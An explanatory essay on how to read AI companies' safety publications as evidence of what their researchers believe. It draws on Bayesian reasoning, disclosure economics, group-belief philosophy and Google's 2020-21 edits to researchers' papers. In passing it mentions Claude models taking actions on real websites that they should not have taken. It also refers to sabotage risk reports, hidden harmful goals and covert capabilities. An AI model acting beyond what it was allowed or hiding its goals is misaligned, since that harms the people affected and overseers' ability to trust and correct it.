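# Reading corporate AI safety publications as evidence of researchers' real beliefs

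## What a lab's safety publication is and who speaks in it

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish research papers, blog posts, test results and legal filings about the dangers of the systems they build. Much of this material concerns alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The hardest case is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, because people may be unable to check its work or correct it. Legislators, journalists and investors read the publications for their findings. Many also read them as a guide to what the companies' researchers think, but even a completely accurate text can be a poor guide to that.

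Two statements from September 2026 show the gap between a lab's safety publication and a researcher's own view. On September 1, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of catastrophic harm as "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A week later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track to." The two statements are compatible, because the card covers existing models and Hubinger's estimate covers whatever anyone may build in the next ten years, but nobody could have worked out his estimate from the card.

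Outsiders care about such beliefs because lab staff see things the public cannot. In August 2026 Anthropic's employees were making heavy use of an unreleased system called Model 2, which the company considered noticeably better than Claude Mythos 5 for much internal work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026). Axios thought it reckless to ignore people with that kind of access, while conceding that nobody can validate their warnings and that critics call them hype meant to raise valuations and invite favourable regulation. Working with Model 2 teaches researchers about that system, but nobody has worked with a superintelligence, so on that subject insiders are extrapolating like everyone else, though from a more advanced system than the public has seen.

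Governments also rely on the companies' judgment. Company safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI, an AI governance research group. Yet much of what researchers think is never written down. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 because many of the field's opinions existed only in people's heads and in lunch conversations. The sample was small, hand-picked and not confined to company staff. The interviewer found the experts more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer.

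### Who drafts, who approves, who answers for it

A signed research paper is the type of safety publication most directly tied to named people. The listed authors run the experiments and write the text, though their employer usually puts it through publication review, in which managers, lawyers or communications staff must approve it before release. If a result turns out to be false, other researchers will trust the authors less. By signing, the authors vouch for the findings, but not for any opinion on whether the company can manage superintelligence, which most papers don't discuss.

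Posts on a research team's blog are less formal and may be signed. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published on the company's Alignment Science Blog, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions. Four people signed the main report, and two others signed the internal review. One of the reviewers was Hubinger, who gave his own figure for the coming decade less than a year later. Posts on a company's main news page tend to be unsigned. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes Claude models doing things on real websites that they should not have done, "we" means the company, which is responsible for the text.

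A system card, or model card, comes out with a new model and describes how the developer tested it. Several teams write the chapters, but the company publishes the card under its own name, and outsiders rarely learn who gave the final approval. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the alignment risk was "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body. Readers could not trace either rating to a person.

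A risk report is a company's argument about how much danger its current models pose and why. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes in detail how to produce one. Internal subject-matter experts assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for gaps and weak methods. The draft and their comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects part of the board, must also approve if the company's case rests heavily on the claim that its models add little to risks other developers already create. The drafters have no vote on approval. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can compare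 it with the published version.

Outside reviewers sometimes write under their own names. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August 2026 report for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. Anthropic's policy also describes fuller external reviews, for which the company says it will restrict reviewers only where confidential information is involved.

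A safety framework, the document in which a company sets out what it will do as its models become more capable, needs approval at a still higher level. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. A framework consists largely of plans and promises, so it is easier to check against the company's conduct than against anyone's beliefs. SB 53 adds some legal force by forbidding developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, but the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The duty and any penalty fall on the company, not on the researcher who wrote the statement.

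Policy staff and lawyers usually write policy submissions, such as replies to a government agency's call for comments, and executives approve them. Researchers may advise on a paragraph. Knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a US federal agency can be a crime, but these submissions consist mostly of predictions and preferences, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove false.

The securities filing is at the far end of this list. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, its lawyers, finance staff and bankers prepare a prospectus, known by its form number as an S-1. The chief executive, the heads of finance and accounting and a majority of the board must sign the registration statement that contains it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company, the signers, the directors and the underwriting banks over a material falsehood or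 a misleading omission. No other document on the list exposes so many individuals to so much liability, and alignment researchers usually have the least to do with writing it. Because shareholders sue mainly over dangers that a company left out, lawyers include every danger they can think of, whether or not anyone at the company is worried about it.

### Belief, free writing, permission and publication

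Authors might not write everything they believe even if they were free to, the company might not allow everything they would write, and some of what it allows might never reach the public. Readers who look to a publication for its authors' opinions overlook these differences.

Authors hold back even when no reviewer asks them to. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 to raise the alarm, wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and voice fear in private. He named nobody, so the claim about phrasing rests on his word. Hubinger, who had not resigned, replied that Coxon was correct and that people at the company do earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, but he did not address the claim about the press. Authors also leave opinions out for practical reasons. An opinion on the next ten years does not fit naturally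 in a paper about one training method, and writing it up properly takes weeks.

The company then decides what to allow. Managers can cut or soften a passage, or delay or refuse the whole text, and some reasons for doing so are legitimate. Anthropic lists legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy as reasons to redact a risk report, and commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. In its October 2026 post on unintended model actions, it withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly because they asked it to. Readers can see that something was removed in these cases, but not when an author drops a paragraph at a manager's suggestion or when the company never releases a study.

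A company's publication may reach readers only in a much shorter form. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages, but many people probably saw only the word "low".

A researcher's agreement with a safety report on present models is almost no evidence of what they believe about superintelligence. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". Part of its case was that an earlier model, similar in training and ability, had been widely used without significant warning signs of stable, hidden, harmful goals. Anthropic noted that this kind of argument can't show that all its future models will be safe enough. The argument requires an earlier model that is not dramatically less capable, so it fails when abilities jump. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observed that the August edition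 also covers misalignment only in present models, including Model 2. It considers how today's models could corrupt later ones, but thezvi would have liked projections as well.

The other confusion is between "we can solve this" and "we are on track to". Alignment is solvable if a solution is possible given enough time and skill, while being on track depends on how fast a company's safety work advances compared with its models' abilities. A researcher can be sure that a solution exists and still expect it to arrive too late. Hubinger said that there was no plan yet and that the company was "not clearly on track", which is a weaker claim than saying it was clearly off track. He could agree with a company publication that called alignment a tractable problem without contradicting either statement.

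### Whether a company can believe anything

One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is titled "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". It is not obvious who "we" refers to, or whether a company can hold a belief.

Margaret Gilbert, a British philosopher of social life, thinks that groups can have beliefs. In "Modelling Collective Belief" (1987) and later work, she argued that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, which means speaking and acting together as a single believer would. No member has to be personally convinced. If a member flatly denies the group's view while speaking for the group, the others have grounds to complain, but members may add a personal opinion if they mark it as personal. Hubinger introduced his 10% with "I personally think", which is the wording we would expect on Gilbert's account.

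Jennifer Lackey, in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), objects that a view like this fails to count some group lies as lies. Her example is a tobacco company whose directors all accept the evidence that smoking causes disease but agree, because of the money at stake, that the company's official position will be that it doesn't. If this joint commitment is enough for belief, the company believes that cigarettes are harmless and its advertisements are sincere, which Lackey considers absurd. She holds instead that a group believes something only if a significant share of its operative members, roughly those with authority over the matter, believe it themselves, on grounds that don't seriously conflict. On her account, a group lies when it states what it believes to be false and means to deceive. A defender of Gilbert can answer that the directors committed themselves only to saying that cigarettes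 are harmless, since in private they would go on planning around the disease. Lackey's account is more useful for learning what researchers think because it ties a company's belief to what its members believe, though it doesn't specify how large a significant share must be.

Suppose a team of ten must publish one sentence on whether its company is on track to align superintelligence. Six members think so and four do not. If the team writes "We believe we are on track", it leaves out the view of the four. A unanimous team could publish the same words, so a reader can't tell from the sentence how many members agreed. A single number would also hide the disagreement. If each of the six puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and each of the four puts it at 30%, the median is 2% and the mean is (6 × 2 + 4 × 30) / 10 = 13.2%, which is nobody's estimate. If all ten must accept the wording, they will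 probably settle on something like "important challenges remain", which any ten researchers would sign.

Graded language does not solve this problem. Anthropic labelled the claims in its August report with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which express the confidence of one imagined author. A reader cannot tell from them whether ten people had mild doubts or six were calm and four were frightened. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports a split of about that size: seven of the experts expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model, and four leaned the other way. The interviewer could report this because the interviews made it possible to count how many people held each view.

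Who the four doubters are also matters. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI whose output people cannot easily check), wrote in the same September exchange that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If the four doubters run the team, they may be its operative members in Lackey's sense, in which case, on her account, the team believes the opposite of what it published.

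## How much a reviewed statement should change a reader's mind

Readers who cannot count the doubters behind a published sentence can still work out how far it should shift their estimate of what one author thinks. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. If the chance that an author is worried about AI is 0.5, the odds of worry are 1 to 1, and if the chance is 0.8 they are 4 to 1. The rule is:

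odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the text would appear if the author is worried, divided by the probability that it would appear if the author is not.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds that an author is worried. A reassuring text appears with probability 0.6 if the author is worried and 0.9 if not. (A worried author may write one because the paper is about something else, or because a manager softened the draft.) An alarmed text appears with probability 0.2 if the author is worried and 0.05 if not. Otherwise, nothing on the subject appears.

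| What appears | Probability if worried | Probability if not worried | Likelihood ratio | Chance of worry afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring text | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| Alarmed text | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.8 |

A reassuring text lowers the chance that its author is worried by only 10 points, because worried authors often publish reassuring texts too. An alarmed text raises that chance by 30 points, because unworried authors seldom write one. With these numbers, the absence of an expected text also raises it by 30 points, though readers rarely notice when a text is missing.

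Strict publication review makes reassuring texts weaker evidence but doesn't weaken alarmed ones, unless the company lets some alarmed texts through because they suit it. Suppose reviewers start blocking half of the alarmed drafts, whoever wrote them, and the authors publish reassuring versions instead. Alarmed texts now appear with probability 0.1 from worried authors and 0.025 from unworried ones. The ratio is still 4, so an alarmed text is as strong evidence of worry as before. Reassuring texts now appear with probability 0.7 from worried authors and 0.925 from unworried ones, so reading one lowers the chance that its author is worried only to 0.43.

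Repeated reassurance adds less evidence than it seems to. Five independent reassuring texts would cut the odds that the researchers are worried from even to (2/3)⁵, or about 1 to 8. But if one communications office holds all five to the same standard, the last four were likely to be reassuring whatever the researchers thought, so the reader's probability that they are worried should stay close to 0.4, its value after the first text.

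All these probabilities are invented. Real ones have to come from cases where someone can compare a text with what its author believed. The method is still useful without them because it makes readers ask how often an author who believed the opposite would have written the same text.

### Studies that never appear

A company can mislead its readers without publishing any false results. Suppose it runs ten studies of a new alignment method. Each study has a 0.7 chance of a favourable result if the method works and a 0.4 chance if it does not. Five of the ten come out favourable, and the company publishes only those five.

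Each success has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.4, so a reader who starts at even odds and sees only those five successes ends up with odds of about 16 to 1 that the method works. Each failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.6, so adding the five failures divides the odds by 32 and leaves them at about 1 to 2. The company's researchers, who saw all ten results, would put the chance that the method works at 34%, while outsiders who had read every published paper would put it at 94%.

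Readers can allow for selective publication if they know how the company chose what to publish. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a similar problem. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product, but the buyer has time for only a few. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. If a reader knows that the company ran ten studies and always publishes the best five, then five favourable papers show only that at least five of the ten succeeded. The probability of this is 0.95 if the method works and 0.37 if it does not, so the odds are about 2.6 to 1, compared with 16 to 1 for a reader who does not know about the selection. Outsiders usually don't know how many studies there were, as with the antidepressant trials that drug companies left unpublished.

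Selection can also affect tests of a single model. Developers can test a model before they add safeguards, which measures what it can do, or afterwards, which measures what an ordinary user can get out of it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that either set of results can mislead on its own, and found that leading companies rarely evaluated both versions. A model that refuses every dangerous request in testing may still have dangerous knowledge, which an attacker who gets past the safeguards can use.

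### What silence means

Economic theory once seemed to show that hiding bad news is pointless. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie, because buyers will count the apples later. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, since he would have said "at least seven" if there were seven. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty, so his best policy is to state the true number.

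Milgrom reached the same result for his salesman when the buyer has time for all the data. Economists call the process unravelling. Sellers with the best news disclose it, which lowers the average quality of those who stay silent. The next best then disclose theirs too, and this continues until only the worst have nothing to gain by disclosing.

The argument depends on what buyers can check. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his analysis must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." An outsider with access to an AI company's model can rerun a published test, but no outsider can confirm that the company has reported all its studies.

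In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price without affecting the company's earnings. One of his answers was that some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them.

A firm's silence is stronger evidence of bad news when the firm is more likely to have evidence. Suppose the truth is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm publishes any good news it has and hides all bad news. If the truth is bad, the firm is always silent. If the truth is good, it is silent only when it has no evidence. A firm that has evidence 80% of the time is therefore silent with probability 1 in the bad case and 0.2 in the good case. If it is silent, the odds that the truth is bad are 5 to 1, a probability of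 0.83. For a firm that has evidence 30% of the time, the probabilities of silence are 1 and 0.7, and the chance that the truth is bad is only 0.59.

The chance that the silent firm is concealing something is even lower, because the truth may be bad without the firm knowing it. It is 0.67 for the well-informed firm and 0.18 for the other. So a reader should be suspicious when a lab says nothing about how its latest model behaved in a test that every developer runs. Silence about whether its methods will work on superintelligence is much weaker evidence of concealment, since nobody has a superintelligence to test.

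Firms also stay silent because disclosure can cost them money. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines this with Dye's idea in a single model. Each manager knows a private cost of disclosure, such as a lost trade secret or a likely lawsuit, and discloses only if the value of the news, minus that cost, is at least the price investors pay for a silent firm. A firm with no information is treated as having an infinite cost. The cost can also be negative, if a firm expects punishment for hiding something. The paper fits the model to managers' earnings forecasts, which include a substantial share of bad news. Classical models without random costs rule this out. Since ordinary firms sometimes announce their own bad news, a lab that does so need not be unusually candid.

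Later events can reveal that an organization was withholding information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered what happens when investors learn of bad news independently. If a manager then releases information showing that matters are less bad than investors feared, the release reveals that the firm had the information all along. Readers can draw the same inference when a lab responds to a leak with a study it had not published.

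Readers are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which informed senders chose whether to show their information to receivers. Senders showed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of a lab's publications rarely get such feedback, because the withheld material stays hidden.

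Outside reviewers could bring readers closer to Milgrom's ideal buyer, provided the company cannot suppress what they write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published commitments of 12 AI developers and gave all 12 a zero on whether they promised that outsiders could write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic has since partly made this promise in its scaling policy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a workable arrangement in which the developer has a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, but the evaluators keep editorial control. This independence matters most for the results that companies have least reason to volunteer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) gives the example of stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards.

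### Cheap talk and costly signals

Much of what labs write about the future cannot be checked. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Cheap talk can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the amount depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

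A standard numerical version of their model shows why. Suppose a system's safety is a number from 0 to 1, every value is equally likely, and only the developer knows the true one. The regulator wants to act on the true number, but the developer wants the regulator to act as if it were 0.1 higher. Each party's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the regulator's action and the action that party wants.

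The regulator cannot rely on exact reports. If it believed them, the developer would add 0.1 to every figure, and the regulator would learn to subtract it. The developer can credibly send at most two messages, "less safe" for values below 0.3 and "safer" for values above. The regulator then acts on the average of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose system is at exactly 0.3 would like the regulator to act on 0.4, halfway between those averages, so it gains nothing by switching messages. Below 0.3 the developer prefers the lower message, and above 0.3 the higher one. If the developer's bias grows to 0.25 or more, the regulator should ignore all its reports.

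MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that a speaker can reveal everything they know when their interests are identical to the listener's. But a company with a moderate bias may be able to credibly convey only a coarse label such as "low risk", however precise its researchers' private estimates are.

Most published claims carry some risk for a company if they are false, because a company caught lying loses trust and may be penalised. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, modelled speakers who lose more the further their statements are from the truth. Nearly all speakers in his model still exaggerate. Listeners expect this and discount what they hear, so a speaker who told the plain truth would seem worse than they are. The exaggeration shrinks as the consequences of lying become more severe. Readers should therefore discount different sentences in the same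 paper by different amounts. A false test score is dangerous for its authors because a rival may repeat the test, whereas an optimistic sentence about superintelligence in the conclusion carries almost no risk for them.

A costly signal is an action or statement that requires enough sacrifice to separate people who hold a belief from people who don't. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes credible signals as pledges or actions that would hurt the maker politically, reputationally or financially if they backed down. Other signals involve an immediate loss, as when the researcher Jacob Coxon gave up shares in order to speak. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard a signal is to fake, meaning how hard it would be to send successfully without doing the thing it stands for. A company can announce a safety team and give it no staff,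 so the announcement is a weak signal. Delaying a finished product for several months is harder to fake.

An expensive signal separates believers from non-believers only if sending it is less worthwhile for non-believers. A full-page newspaper advertisement about AI safety costs a sincere company and an insincere one the same, and if both expect to gain the same goodwill from it, both will buy it. Giving up shares is different because a person who expects AI to go well has more reason to keep their shares.

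### Statements against interest

Courts have long used a version of this reasoning. They usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) of the US *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception when the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement threatened their money, property or legal position so seriously that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In terms of Bayes' rule, that risk makes someone who thinks the statement is false unlikely to make it, which raises the likelihood ratio.

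In criminal cases, a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability also needs corroboration. Since December 2024, courts judging whether such a statement is trustworthy must consider all the circumstances, including any evidence that undermines it, according to the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*.

The most useful case for readers of corporate documents is *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris confessed to transporting it, said it belonged to a man named Williamson, and later refused to testify. The US Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's own interest covers only the individual remarks that incriminated Harris himself. Confessing did not make his accusation of Williamson more credible. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor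 noted that mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie, especially when the truth is self-incriminating.

A company might admit in a risk report that it made a serious training error, then rate the overall danger as very low. The admission is good evidence that the error happened, but it doesn't support the rating. Readers may still trust the rating more because they have just seen the company criticise itself.

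Four justices would have excluded Harris's whole confession. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted that police had caught him red-handed, so his admissions added little to the case against him, while the rest of his story shifted the blame. A lab's admission is likewise weaker evidence if a journalist or an outside evaluator already has the facts.

### Whether extinction warnings are marketing

A company that says AI could kill everyone may be speaking only partly against its own interest. The statement may frighten off customers and recruits, invite strict regulation, and help a future plaintiff show that the company knew of the danger. But it also implies that the company's technology is enormously powerful, which investors may like to hear, and it can encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

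The suspicion that AI companies warn about risk for commercial reasons dates back to at least 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most capable models. Two weeks later, he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI.

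An AI company can promote its product by warning about it, because an AI system able to overpower humanity would have abilities that customers would pay a great deal for. This weakens the common reply that other industries avoid drawing attention to their products' dangers. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades playing down the harm their products did, and no airline advertises by saying that its planes might crash. But causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette more enjoyable, whereas the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous would also make it valuable to customers.

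Even if the marketing theory is right, it shows less than its supporters often suggest, because a warning would still be weak evidence of worry. A person can profit from a warning and also believe it. Suppose that warnings are profitable, so that unworried authors issue them with probability 0.3 and worried ones with probability 0.4. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 4/3, and a warning raises the chance of worry from 0.5 to 0.57 instead of 0.8. A warning would be evidence of calm only if unworried authors issued warnings more often than worried ones, and it is hard to see why they would.

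A reader who gives the two theories equal weight before seeing the warning should average the probabilities of a warning under each. Worried authors then issue warnings with probability 0.3 and unworried ones with probability 0.175, so the chance that the warning comes from worried authors is 0.63. This is below the midpoint between 0.57 and 0.8 because warnings are more common if they are advantageous, so seeing one is also some evidence that they are.

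Evidence that a speaker held the view before having anything to sell could help to separate the two readings. In February 2015, ten months before the launch of OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He can't have been promoting OpenAI's products, though the post does not show what he thought in 2023. University professors with no AI company to promote also signed the 2023 statement. Their signatures make it less likely that the companies invented the worry, but are poor evidence of what any particular executive thinks.

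The weight a warning deserves also depends on its content. The lesson of *Williamson* is to separate the damaging part of a statement from the flattering part. A company flatters itself when it says "Our systems may soon be powerful enough to be dangerous", but not when it says "We do not have a plan to control them". Evan Hubinger's remark about Anthropic was of the second kind, so it is very unlikely that a sales team asked for it.

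Companies that believe their own warnings should also accept rules that bind them. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophe if their models cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed the bill and said the federal government should handle such regulation. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI's opposition is somewhat more likely if its warnings were marketing, but a company that believed its warnings might also sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state laws.

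The most useful comparison would be between what people say in public and what they say to colleagues. If warnings are mainly marketing, executives should sound more alarmed in public than in private. Coxon's account of Anthropic suggests the opposite, but internal messages from before a dispute began would be better evidence because they were not written for the public.

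## Google: edited wording, delayed papers and personal posts

In 2020 and 2021, reporters obtained drafts and internal emails from Google, so outsiders can compare what some of its researchers first wrote with what the company let them publish. None of the papers was about superintelligence, but they provide the best-documented case of publication review changing AI researchers' words.

### The "sensitive topics" review

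Google already checked its scientists' papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets. In about June 2020, it also began requiring researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing a "sensitive topic", Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that December. Internal web pages listed dozens of these topics, including China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Because the consultation came before the research, it could discourage researchers from starting a study at all, in which case there would be no draft to leak.

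Dave and Dastin also learned that Google had asked researchers on at least three papers not to show its technology in a negative light. One paper was about aligning recommendation software, such as YouTube's, with human values. Another was about AI that understands a foreign language. In the third, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that a language model can repeat private details from its training text. Nicholas Carlini, then a security researcher at Google, described the edits to that paper in an email to hundreds of colleagues. Reuters revealed the email in February 2021 in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*.

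| Paper | Before review | After review | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation software | "concerns" that it can promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" | it can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content" | Draft that Reuters saw |
| Recommendation software | A mention of YouTube | No Google products | Same draft and a researcher's message to reviewers |
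| Foreign-language AI | A stronger reference to mistakes by Google Translate | A statement that the authors used Google Translate, and another that they fixed "inaccurate translations" | One unnamed source |
| Training data | "concerns" | "considerations" | Carlini's email |
| Training data | "dangers" | "risks" | Carlini's email |
| Training data | How leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | Nothing | One unnamed source |

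The recommendation paper is the closest of the three to alignment research. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft and the published sentence could both be true, since the same software can spread accurate or false information depending on what its designers reward. But the published version suggests that its authors were not worried, although the draft showed that they were. The published paper also did not credit Google researchers, for reasons Reuters could not establish, so most readers could not have known that Google had reviewed it.

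These cases don't show how often Google softened papers. Jeff Dean, who ran the research division, said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The three that Reuters identified became known because people inside the company objected or talked.

### What the lawyers took out

Carlini's paper had 12 authors, four of them at Google. They generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and picked out 1,800 that looked suspicious. Of these, 604 contained text copied word for word from the training data. One included a real person's name, address, email address, and phone and fax numbers. Google's researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about the paper before it came out.

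In his own email, dated February 8, 2021, Carlini called the lawyers' edits "deeply insidious". He argued that if academics write that they have a "concern" and a Google lawyer makes them change it to sound nicer, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in." Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It told Reuters that it had no objection to the subject but had found some legal terms used inaccurately and had edited the text thoroughly as a result.

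Google's explanation fits the lawyers' removal of "breach" and "sensitive", which both have particular meanings in privacy law. It fits the change from "concerns" to "considerations" much less well, because "concerns" isn't a legal term. A lawyer might still want to remove it, since a plaintiff could quote it as proof that Google knew of a danger. Whatever the motive, if lawyers turn every "concerns" into "considerations", worried and unworried authors publish the same word, so the word has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence of worry.

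The review affected the paper's substance too. According to Carlini's email, lawyers required the authors to delete references to Google technology and the finding that the model leaked copyrighted text. Four co-authors who did not work at Google included some of the missing material in a December 2020 blog post about the same research, *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, which the website AIhub later republished (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021). They showed GPT-3 reciting about a page of a Harry Potter novel and discussed whether this infringes copyright. They also wrote that memorising personal data "likely does not constitute" the appropriate security that European law requires.

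So readers can sometimes detect review without a leak by comparing what co-authors with different employers write about the same experiments. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the four outsiders may have been more interested in the law than their colleagues at Google were. In this case, Carlini's email removes most of the doubt.

Schneier (2021), in *Extracting Personal Information from Large Language Models Like GPT-2*, reproduced the paper's abstract as it stood in January 2021. It included the sentence "For example, we find that larger models are more vulnerable than smaller models." In the version revised that June, the sentence begins with "Worryingly" instead of "For example". The finding is the same, but the new word shows what the authors thought of it. The revised text also mentions that Gmail's autocomplete learned from users' private messages, the kind of reference to Google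 technology that Carlini said the lawyers had cut. Google may have relented by then, or the authors may have rewritten the text for some other reason.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

Google went beyond editing when executives demanded that Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, retract a paper or remove the Google authors' names from it, according to Fortune (2021). Gebru, her colleagues and outside academics had argued in the paper that large language models could harm marginalised groups and that training them harmed the environment. Gebru left in early December 2020. She says Google fired her after she questioned the order, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

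Google said it objected to the paper's quality. Dean complained that it dwelt on potential harms without discussing work under way to reduce them. At a staff meeting in February 2021, he also criticized it for citing environmental data that was "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures. Gebru defended the citation, telling Reuters that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the paper. Dean had a point about the data. In April 2021, he and other Google researchers published calculations suggesting that a widely cited estimate of the emissions from one model's design search was 88 times too high. But reviewers normally ask authors to correct a bad figure, and demanding that a company's name come off the paper doesn't correct it.

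The paper appeared in early 2021 without any Google affiliation. Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and said through her lawyer that the company had ordered her to remove her name. The title, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, includes the word "dangers", which Google's lawyers had replaced with "risks" in Carlini's paper. Readers could learn what the authors believed, but not from a publication with Google's name on it. If a company removes its name from its researchers' most critical papers, the papers that keep the name will make the researchers look less worried than they are.

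The dispute is weaker evidence of what the rest of Google's staff believed. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, and a group of AI researchers told management they had lost trust in the vice president who dismissed her, according to Fortune (2020). Those protests were about how Google had treated a colleague, and someone could have signed the letter while thinking Gebru's paper was wrong about language models.

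### What Google changed

At the same February meeting, Dean said that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and that he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risk and help scientists through the reviews. Managers promised to introduce it by the end of June and said that most papers would not need extra vetting. Ghahramani told staff that the company had to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research. Google also put ten teams working on subjects such as bias and accessibility under a new head, Marian Croak. That month it fired Mitchell for moving files out of the company. She said she had done so to draw attention to discrimination and to Gebru's dismissal.

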